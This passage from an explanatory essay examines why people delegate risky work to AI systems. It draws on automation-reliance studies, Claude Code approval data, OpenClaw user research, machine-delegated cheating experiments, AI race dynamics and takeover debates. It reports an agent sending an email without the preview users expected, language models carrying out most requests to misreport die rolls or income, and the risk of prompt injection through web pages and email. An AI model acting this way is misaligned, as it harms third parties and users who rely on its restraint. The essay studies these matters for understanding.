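Participants were slow to react to both successes and failures, so slow updating can keep a good opinion of an AI too high or a poor opinion too low. This helps explain why people keep relying on a system they first thought well of. It does much less to explain why people accept risk from an AI they already regard as inferior, because they would be slow to think better of it, and Biswas and colleagues found that people delegated less when they expected the AI to be less accurate.

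### When people abandon a system that errs

There is also good evidence that seeing a system fail can make people too reluctant to use it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this response. In five experiments, participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person after seeing both make the same mistake.

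This need not conflict with slow updating, because a small change in belief can reverse a choice. Suppose someone thinks an algorithm is right 62% of the time and that they are right 60% of the time. If one error lowers their estimate for the algorithm to 59%, they should switch to their own judgement. Someone whose estimate for the algorithm starts at 90% can see several errors and still have good reason to stay with it. The studies also measured different things, since Biswas and colleagues recorded how far beliefs moved, while Dietvorst and colleagues recorded which of two forecasters people chose.

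Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance also made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

Reviews of many studies do not show that people generally trust machines too much or too little. According to Robinette, Howard and Wagner, Hancock and colleagues combined the results of 11 papers on trust in robots and found that trust was most strongly associated with the robot's performance. The correlation was 0.34, which leaves most of the variation in trust unexplained. Recchia and colleagues describe a larger analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better, which could not have happened if people had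 always followed it.

People who outperform an AI therefore seem to get some value from it without always deferring to it. That is encouraging for people who correctly believe an AI is inferior, but these results are averages, and people may still have followed bad advice in individual decisions.

### Conditions that make people stay or leave

Whether people notice an alternative appears to matter a great deal. In Dietvorst and his co-authors' experiments, participants could choose a human forecaster, and many did. In the virtual mazes, the researchers asked participants on screen whether they wanted the robot. Nobody asked the people in the smoky hallway, and many overlooked the door they had come in through. Robinette, Howard and Wagner also cite studies by Desai and colleagues in which robot operators could take control themselves, and typically stopped using the robot's autonomous mode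 when it performed badly.

Wagner and colleagues describe a virtual version of the office experiment in which a robot led participants to a meeting room, directly or by a roundabout route, and then offered to guide them out when an emergency began. People were much less willing to follow it if it had taken the roundabout route. The events closely resembled those of the staged fire, so the different result must come from the setting. Participants in the virtual office had an explicit choice, and they faced no smoke or physical robot. Wagner and colleagues also mention an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the bin when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it did so over a video link. The robot's physical presence may therefore have contributed to the different result.

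Urgency can increase or reduce people's reliance on a system. The virtual emergency made people choose the robot less often, perhaps because higher stakes gave them a reason to think about the decision. Real smoke and an alarm may leave people too little time or attention to look for another option, so they follow the nearest guidance. The 30-second limit in the puzzle experiment did not make people abandon the chatbot, and such a limit makes it harder to work out an answer alone. Urgency probably increases reliance when following the system is quicker than finding an alternative, and makes people more cautious when both options are equally easy.

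Feedback about a system's failures reduces reliance most when it is immediate and clearly about the task at hand. In the main experiment, everyone followed the robot during the fire even after seeing it get lost earlier, but some people did not follow a robot that pointed to a blocked, dark room. Telling people straight away that an answer was wrong, and paying them for correct ones, doubled how often they rejected the chatbot's bad advice. Failures that are discovered weeks later, or seem to belong to a different task, should have less effect. People who use an AI agent for email, files and payments may therefore still trust it with one job after it bungles another, although some of the disappointment should carry over, as it did between grammar and trip planning.

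None of these experiments varied who would take the blame. People who failed to get out of the virtual building were upset, some with the robot and some with themselves. The prospect of blame could well make people more likely to follow an official guide, because they can blame the guide if they get lost following it but only themselves if they get lost after ignoring it. Researchers could test this by repeating the staged fire and telling some participants beforehand that the building's owner is responsible for the robot's mistakes, and others that they are responsible for finding their own way.

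## How users widen the permissions of AI agents

Most experiments on reliance last a single session and have low stakes. Outside the laboratory, people use AI agents for months with their own files and accounts, and they decide how much freedom to give the agents.

### What an agent can reach and when it must ask

An agent's permissions determine what it can access, such as files, programs and accounts, and which actions it may take without asking. Summer Yue widened OpenClaw's access when she moved it from an unimportant inbox to her real one. She tried to limit its actions by telling it to wait for her approval.

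OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and change files, run commands, use a web browser and send messages through chat apps. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes why this access is risky. A web page or email may contain text from an attacker that the agent mistakes for instructions. Add-ons written by strangers can change what the agent does, and because the agent stores information between sessions, one bad instruction can affect later tasks. An attack that would make an ordinary chatbot give a bad answer may make an agent send a message or delete a file.

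Requiring approval for every action limits this danger. The agent shows the user each action and waits for approval before taking it. In early 2026 this was the default in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four instructions from the user, and each sets off around ten actions on average. The user would therefore have to approve about 40 actions. At 10 seconds each, this would take nearly seven minutes, and the user could not leave the computer during that time, so the agent would save less effort.

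People who frequently have to approve an AI agent's actions may stop reading what they approve. The software developer Simon Willison calls this confirmation fatigue and doubts that constant approval leads to safe behaviour. If he is right, people who switch approvals off may give up less protection than it seems.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 past sessions turned on full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 past sessions did so in over 40%.

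Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working on an instruction and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

The gradual rise in automatic approval may reflect automation complacency, with users growing careless. But people may also have needed time to discover the setting or to adjust the product to their taste. Interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for approving each action before it happens, because by then the agent has already started. Half of all turns last no more than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away can easily miss the chance to step in.

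Anthropic favours another explanation, that users learn to supervise more selectively. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Someone who ignores routine edits but stops the agent before it changes the wrong database may well be supervising better than someone who clicks "OK" on every action.

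The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users became more attentive, because the switch to automatic approval could produce it on its own. Suppose all users, new and experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If 20% of sessions use automatic approval, they interrupt 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% of turns. If 40% do, they interrupt 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. These are the observed rates, although nobody in the example became more attentive. The gap between 1% and 21% is very large, so something else probably contributed, such as experienced users giving the agent harder tasks. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would help settle this.

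Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%.

The figures also don't show that individual users changed, because heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

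Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions offers some support for selective supervision. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Each instruction led to about 5 actions for novices and about 12 for experts. Sessions rated intermediate or higher had success confirmed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. People who let the agent do more per instruction thus tended to get better results. However, Claude based its ratings partly on what users asked the agent to verify and on who corrected whom, so users were rated as more expert partly because they supervised well.

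In the small coding study described earlier, knowing the subject seemed to help people fix hidden defects, but having used the agent many times did not. Selective supervision may therefore be a more likely explanation for people who know the subject well than for people who have simply used the agent a lot.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because long tasks have more steps to approve. Claude classified only 0.8% of all the actions as irreversible, so most of what people left to these agents could probably be undone.

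Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it has a commercial interest in people trusting that product with longer work. This interest matters more for how the company interprets approvals and interruptions than for how it counts them, because counting them is relatively simple. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. That conclusion suits its business, although confirmation fatigue is a good independent reason to agree with it. The figures on approvals and interruptions also come almost entirely from programming, where users can test the results. Users may be slower to stop approving each action, or less wise to do so, where checking the work is as hard as doing it.

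The February figures also describe an older version of the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would replace user approval on most of its plans. The check allows actions it classes as safe and blocks those it classes as risky. Anthropic says the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's own tests, though Willison notes that it would still miss some damaging actions. In October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. In January users had to decide to turn approvals off, but new users may never have thought about it. Later usage figures will therefore be weaker evidence that people knowingly accept a risk.

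### What OpenClaw users write about

OpenClaw has no comparable usage records, but its users often write about it. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned the agent. A language model picked out those in which people described using OpenClaw or trying to, then labelled what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent was involved and whether the writer got what they wanted. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 also reported a consequence of using the agent.

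Only 1,026 of those 44,767 posts (2.3%) were mainly about exposure to risk, which the researchers defined as harm that the writer reported or clearly expected. By comparison, 6,955 were about the money and computing resources the agent used, and 1,914 were about the work of supervising it.

The 2.3% does not measure the share of users who saw a risk. Each post was labeled with only one consequence, so a post that praised the agent's work and briefly mentioned a danger may count only as praise. The researchers could not tell how many posts came from the same person, and people may also leave out risks they consider obvious. People were much more likely to write about danger when they wrote about the agent's access and who controlled it. Of the 2,425 such posts that reported a consequence, 30% reported a risk, more than any other consequence.

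The labels are also imperfect. On a sample of 400 posts, the model's labels matched those of human coders at least 90% of the time for every kind of label, but the model did less well on some rare categories, and risk exposure is rare. The true agreement could also be lower than measured, because the researchers had used the same sample to develop their definitions and the coders saw the model's labels before choosing their own.

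In the posts about risk, users mostly described the access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered. One listed known security flaws and complained that the default settings left the agent open to outsiders. Another was afraid to connect the agent to their company's data. That user knew of a risk but had apparently not accepted it, so not every post about risk shows someone knowingly accepting it.

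This finding comes from one researcher's reading of 20 excerpts, chosen at random from 719 posts about both access and risk. If 10% of those posts had described real damage, a sample of 20 would still have a 12% chance of including none of them. Early adopters wrote the posts before the widely reported agent incidents of that summer.

Other excerpts show users giving OpenClaw more access and autonomy. A user with no coding knowledge wanted it to open programs, search the web and work by itself. Another was arranging a phone number and debit card access for it. Ma and colleagues found that users often valued the time they saved more than the quality of the work. When the agent proved unreliable, users tended to ask less of it or change its underlying language model, and few stopped delegating.

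Requests for approval annoyed some users. One asked how to stop the agent from requesting permission for things they had already told it to do, and thought the requests meant they had set it up wrongly. Another had to keep a browser open to authorise each step because the approval windows did not appear on the machine running the agent. People may therefore widen permissions because the approval system works badly, without deciding that the agent deserves more freedom.

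Some users set limits instead, and so accept less risk than the word "autonomous" suggests. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it could not reach their files. Another let it work freely but did not let it send anything without a human involved.

### An email sent without a preview

People can also give an agent more freedom than they mean to. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. Before starting, 15 said they were concerned about security and unintended actions, and 14 about the privacy of their files or accounts.

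In one task, students had the agent write and send an email to a professor, and it sent the email without showing them the text first. They rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. Their trust in the agent fell to 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the other tasks. All 20 students commented that it had sent the email without asking.

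Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret: users regret letting an agent act even though it did the job well. They attribute it to the agent doing more than users would have authorised. But the task was to send the email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it while still expecting a chance to review it first. Students seem to have assumed they would get a final check, though they never asked for one. They knew the agent could do something unintended, but not that it would send the email as soon as they told it to.

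Students may have reacted this way partly because the agent did the email task poorly. They rated its success at 3.70, the lowest of the five tasks, and rated each of the others at least 4.30. Task order may also have affected the results, since everyone did the tasks in the same order. The email task also differed from the others in more than one way, because the message reached another person and could not be recalled. Students were much less worried about approving the agent's check of whether coursework was ready to submit. A mistake there could have mattered more, but they could verify the answer before acting on it.

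After the experiment, 18 of the 20 participants rated OpenClaw riskier than ordinary chatbots, yet none ruled out using it. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. At least five of those seven had rated it riskier than chatbots, so they are willing to accept a risk they recognise. The experiment did not require them to take that risk, because it used invented documents and a test email account.

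### What people say they would hand over

The survey of 289 US adults mentioned earlier shows a similar mix of willingness and caution. Wheeler and colleagues asked each person about nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, personal finance or mental health. For each task, people said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers, "a lot" in 26% and "none" in 16%.

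The share of people who wanted to hand over everything was highest for communication, at 25%. This seems to conflict with the students' reaction to the email, although the survey's communication questions covered five tasks. People may like the idea of an agent handling their messages until it actually sends one. They may also take a final check for granted, as the students did. When respondents described in their own words how the AI should work, only 9% of usable answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or overrule what it did. For mental health and emotional support, by contrast, 32% wanted no AI involvement.

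The survey also comes closest to measuring perceived inferiority. On a five-point scale, respondents trusted AI agents less (3.02) than human workers (3.41) or teams of humans and AI (3.43). But they were rating other workers, and did not say whether they could do the task better themselves. People can also distrust a capable agent because they suspect that it serves its maker's interests. The question about delegation asked people to imagine a system that could do the whole task, so the answers show little about what they would delegate to one they thought was bad at it.

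### How far users knowingly accept the risk

| Evidence | Belief that the AI is inferior | Knowledge of the risk | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage data | Not measured | Not measured | Real work |
| Ma and colleagues | Not measured | Only where posts mention it | Users' own accounts |
| Pochampally and colleagues | Not measured | Measured before and after use | Test account and invented files |
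| Wheeler and colleagues | Trust in AI compared with human workers | Privacy concerns | None, imagined tasks |

The strongest sign outside the laboratory that people knowingly accept risk from AI is that some turned off a safeguard. Claude Code asked for approval by default, and a user who has seen a few of these requests has good reason to realise that some actions could do harm. This is an inference, like the earlier one about what Yue knew. After hundreds of uneventful sessions, though, users may know that harm is possible but think it too unlikely to matter.

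A permission granted for one task can also stay in place for later ones. Someone who gives an agent access to their mailbox to sort newsletters also exposes messages from their bank, including future ones. They may have understood the risk of the first task without considering the later tasks.

None of these sources shows whether people widened the permissions of agents they considered less capable than themselves. Someone who thinks the agent is the better programmer has a reason to stop approving its work. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This suggests that, within a single session, users may have thought Claude worse than they were at deciding what to build but better at writing the code. If so, when they stopped approving its commands, they were deferring to a system they thought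 superior at that part of the work.

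## Responsibility, competition and harm that falls on others

People accept a risk more easily when someone else will suffer the damage or take the blame. A user who turns off an agent's approval requests mostly puts their own files and accounts at risk, but an agent can also send a customer the wrong bill or leak a colleague's address. The person who chose to use the agent may then lose very little.

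### When other people bear most of the loss

In the earlier worked example of a 30-minute task, the user bears the whole loss from an error. Suppose instead that an error causes a loss of 5,000 units and the user bears only 2% of it, or 100 units. The times and error rates stay the same.

| Way of working | Cost to the user | Cost to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 35 | 245 | 280 |
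| AI, unchecked | 12 | 490 | 502 |
| AI, checked | 16 | 294 | 310 |

Handing over the task unchecked is the user's best option, so they can choose it without misjudging anything. It leaves them 23 units better off than if they worked alone, but leaves other people 245 units worse off. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

Checking would become worthwhile once the user bore 4% of the loss, and working alone once the user bore 40%. A user who paid for a third of the damage would therefore still delegate. Making users liable for the whole loss would change their choice only if victims usually received compensation. If victims trace the harm and win compensation one time in 50, the user expects to pay 2% of the loss, the same share as at the start of the example.

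This explains why a person would let an inferior system put others at risk, but not why they would put themselves at risk. It also assumes that users are indifferent to harm to other people. A user who gave other people's losses about two-fifths as much weight as their own would do the task alone. So it matters whether handing work to a machine makes people care less about the harm it does.

### Cheating through a machine

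*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, used 13 experiments to test whether people act less honestly when a machine acts for them. The main task in these experiments was a standard test of honesty in which participants saw a die roll and reported the result. They earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

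In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple machine in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose training data from an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player | About 50% |
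| Machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers' explanation is that people find cheating morally uncomfortable because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to cheat, without ever having to say "report a six when I roll a two". Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, calls this a "convenient moral distance between people and their actions" in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Moral distance here means a separation between people and the wrong they cause, which makes it easier to commit.

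The 15% figure is close to what chance would produce. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. But random choices would also have put only about 14% at the profit end. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, over 84% of people using the dial cheated, and between a third and a half of them cheated as much as they could. That is at least 28% of all dial users, so many must have chosen profit on purpose.

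Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules for the machine instead of reporting the rolls themselves. The researchers had not expected this drop, and vague instructions can't explain it. Writing one false rule may feel less like lying than repeatedly entering false numbers. Having the machine make the report may also be enough to reduce honesty.

In another experiment, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. Köbis and colleagues predicted that the training data and the dial would attract more people than the explicit rules, because they make it easier to deny having asked for cheating. But about half of the participants delegated with each method, and those who did were about as honest as people in the first experiment. Moral distance therefore seems to affect what people ask a machine to do, but these results do not suggest that it makes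 them more likely to use one. After later experiments, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

The researchers also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern. They inferred moral distance from what people did, and other explanations remain possible. For example, some participants may have taken a dial labelled "maximize profit" as permission to do so.

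### Whether the agent obeys

A person who wants to cheat through a human assistant has to find one who is willing. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task in their own words, once for a person and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating when writing to the chatbot. The experiment therefore doesn't support Rahwan's suggestion that AI may lead people to request things they would not ask of other humans.

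The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The people earned a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted, so they lost money if they refused to cheat. They still carried out only 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for the chatbot and GPT-4 received those meant for people.

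In another experiment, the loss fell on someone else. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and a 35% tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross. They wanted slightly less of their income declared when the agent was a chatbot (82.9%) than when it was a human (85.0%). When participants asked an agent to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time.

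However, human agents were no more likely than GPT-4 to be completely honest in the tax task. Both declared the full income in 35% of these cases. Human agents declared part of the income 39% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-4.

Three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also usually complied. The most effective safeguard was a sentence forbidding misreporting at the end of the user's request. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective, especially with the newer models. Someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add this sentence, so a company would have to insert it and foresee each kind of cheating. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may refuse more often.

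Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, fear of punishment and control, but did not test whether they thought the machine was less capable than they were. Participants also risked little, because a false report carried no penalty. The experiments do suggest a reason to prefer a low-status assistant. A junior colleague may object to a dishonest request, which protects the people it would harm. A system that does as it is told removes that protection, however capable its user thinks it is.

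### Who takes the blame

Delegation can also move blame from one person to another. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed this with human delegates in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), which Köbis and colleagues cite. One participant could divide money among four people or leave the choice to someone else, and those who got an unfair share could punish the others. They mostly punished whoever had made the final choice. Delegating to a machine might not shift blame in the same way, because a machine can't be fined. The blame has to go to a person or a company, and it is unclear which.

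In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the technology and the reputation of the company behind it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Many accounts blamed the pilots, who did make serious errors. But automation had also left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when their instrument readings were unreliable.

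A firm can create a moral crumple zone by adding a human reviewer to an AI system. Reviewers may well let most hidden errors through, as they did in the coding study, but if the firm holds them responsible for those errors, it gets the system's speed and someone to blame. Its managers are then in much the same position as the user who bears 2% of the loss. They can find the system worth using even when they know that it is worse than a person and that the reviewer will miss many of its errors.

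A reviewer who expects to take the blame for a machine's mistakes has a good reason to avoid the machine, so moral crumple zones explain why managers accept the risk better than they explain why operators do. Operators may not expect the blame, or may have no choice, like the 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey whose job requires them to use AI. Elish's evidence consists of case histories she chose to illustrate the idea, so it shows that blame can shift to operators but not how often it does.

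Using AI might also make people feel less responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving vehicles in which respondents said they accepted responsibility for what the vehicle did. But the more they trusted it, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Their sense of agency, or feeling of being the one who acts, had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control. The researchers suspect that many users feel free to leave a problem to the machine. A simpler reading is that people become complacent and pay less attention to a system they trust, which has little to do with blame.

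### Why firms may rush when they would rather wait

Competition can lead a firm to accept a risk even if it would bear much of the damage. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to be cautious, by testing a system fully before release, or to rush. The first number in each cell of the table is A's payoff and the second is B's. The figures are invented, and higher is better.

| | B is cautious | B rushes |
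|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best when both are cautious. If A expects B to be cautious, A should be cautious too, because caution then earns it 4 and rushing earns it 3. But if A expects B to rush, A should also rush, because rushing then earns it 2 and caution earns it 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

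Whether A should be cautious depends on q, the probability it assigns to B being cautious. Caution gives A an average payoff of 4q, and rushing gives it 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, so caution is better only when q is more than 2/3. A company that is 60% sure its rival will be cautious should therefore rush, although both would be better off if both waited, and both may know it.

Caution is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose a company has five rivals and benefits from caution only if all five are cautious too. Even if each is 90% likely to be cautious, and they decide independently, the chance that all five will be is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The company would have to be about 92% sure of each rival before it was safe to wait.

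The situation is worse if getting ahead is very profitable. If rushing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by rushing, whatever the other did, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would no longer help, because a company certain that its rival would be cautious would still rush.

Rushing alone may be worth 5 only because outsiders bear the damage. If a company that rushes has to pay an average of 1.5 units for that damage, rushing alone is worth 3.5 and rushing together 0.5. Joint caution is then the best outcome for both companies again, and each needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will wait for waiting to make sense. Liability that is too low to make companies wait regardless of what their rivals do can therefore still make waiting worthwhile if they trust their rivals to wait too.

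A company can act this way without thinking its AI system is safe or more capable than people. The model explains why a company would accept known risk and exposure, but doesn't address whether it considers the system inferior. The same reasoning can apply to an employee who expects colleagues to use AI and doesn't want to look slow beside them.

### Whether the public accepts the race

The rival can also be another country. President Trump often answers questions about the lack of limits on AI by saying that the US industry would fall behind its Chinese competitors, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

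Many Americans seem to share both the worry and the wish to compete. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and respondents generally preferred to slow it down. The United States can slow down and still develop AI faster than China only if China is slower still, so these answers fit the stag hunt quite well.

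A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September seems to show something different. Of 1,277 adults, 73% said it was more important for the country to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*).

The wording probably explains most of the difference. CBS respondents could say they worried about harm and also wanted to beat China, while Reuters/Ipsos made people choose. The Reuters/Ipsos question also used a phrase few would object to, "safely and responsibly", and described the competition as "the rest of the world", a less vivid rival than China.

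In the Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of September, 81% put safety above staying ahead, and 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. At least half of the respondents must have said both, since the two figures add up to 150%. Gallup likewise found that 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, while majorities in every major group wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security.

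Many people, though, see beating China in AI as desirable but not urgent. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered several degrees of importance in June, only about four in ten adults called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half rated competition with China that highly, far fewer than did so for keeping AI under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

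Support for caution may weaken when a question mentions a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, and another 47% wanted to slow it down for that purpose. Politico's September poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to that question were split, even though most saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize the lead over other countries.

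People do not always change their answer when a question mentions a drawback. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April. A majority preferred stricter rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead to China. The two polls may not be directly comparable, since "stricter rules" may sound like a smaller sacrifice than "slow down" and the polls were five months apart.

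These polls show that many people want both safety and a lead, but they don't show that fear of rivals is why people accept the risk. To test that, a pollster would have to ask one random group whether the United States should slow down alone and another whether it should slow down if China verifiably did the same. If the situation is a stag hunt, support should be much higher in the second group. Respondents who think the danger is small, or who want the lead for its own sake, should give the same answer whichever question they are asked.

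### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies themselves asked for slower AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the essay's three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment.

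A company in a stag hunt would take precautions alone if they would lose it little when nobody followed, but would wait for the others before taking any that could lose it the lead. Outside evaluators could make those riskier precautions easier to take, because a company that lets them in gives its rivals a better reason to believe it is being careful.

But three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. If so, a company can sometimes be cautious alone without losing too much, and being second may be less disastrous than the 0 in the table suggests. In the model, however, a rival that rejects a common slowdown also lowers everyone else's estimate of q.

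At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, agreed with Trump on voluntary safety principles such as working with independent auditors. CNA reports that the agreement states no consequences for companies that don't comply. A promise without penalties can still be useful in a stag hunt, where each company wants to be cautious if the others are, but it is almost useless in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody outside the companies knows which situation they are in, and their leaders may not be sure either.

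These executives illustrate only part of the puzzle. They know of the risk and their companies keep creating it, but they worry about how capable the systems are becoming.

Competition can also be an excuse. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in the Los Angeles Times, objected to the argument about China, which she put as "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it." A company that says others will build a dangerous system anyway may be right about that, but it doesn't follow that the company must build one too. Suppose each of two companies is about to release a system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the other. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%. If one holds back, the chance falls by about half, to 1%, even though its rival goes ahead.

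Holding back would make things worse only if it raised the rival's own risk above 1.99%, for example because the rival won more customers and released its system more widely. That can happen, and it is the defensible version of the argument, but a company that relies on it should be able to give evidence that its particular rival would respond this way. The company should also consider whether the rival would slow down instead, since its own haste may be why the rival is hurrying.

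If a company says it is rushing because of its rivals, its behavior once that excuse is gone would be better evidence of its motives than anything it says about them. If the real reason is fear of being cautious alone, the company should welcome inspections and binding rules that cover everyone, and should slow down once it can see that the others have. A company that opposes such rules, or finds a new reason to hurry after its rivals slow down, was probably not rushing because of them.

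## Whether a system regarded as weaker could come to dominate

People who consider an AI system inferior may also accept its risks because they are sure it could never take control. They can expect it to delete emails and get bills wrong and still believe that AI could never dominate.

### The case against a takeover

The psychologist Steven Pinker set out this view in 2018 in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans combine reasoning with a drive to defeat rivals because both evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. A machine designed by engineers need not have that drive. Pinker also thinks of intelligence as a collection of skills for particular problems, rather than a single power that a machine could have in unlimited amounts.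 Each skill depends on knowledge that takes time to gather.

Pinker adds that without human cooperation, even a machine that wanted power would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who says an AI system with a design for a faster chip would still need a factory, energy and materials from around the world. People can also switch a machine off, as an astronaut does in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

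The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Among intelligent animals, they note, female orangutans do not seek dominance and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males of both species sometimes fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They write that even if armies of robots fought a world war, "the robots will remain under our command".

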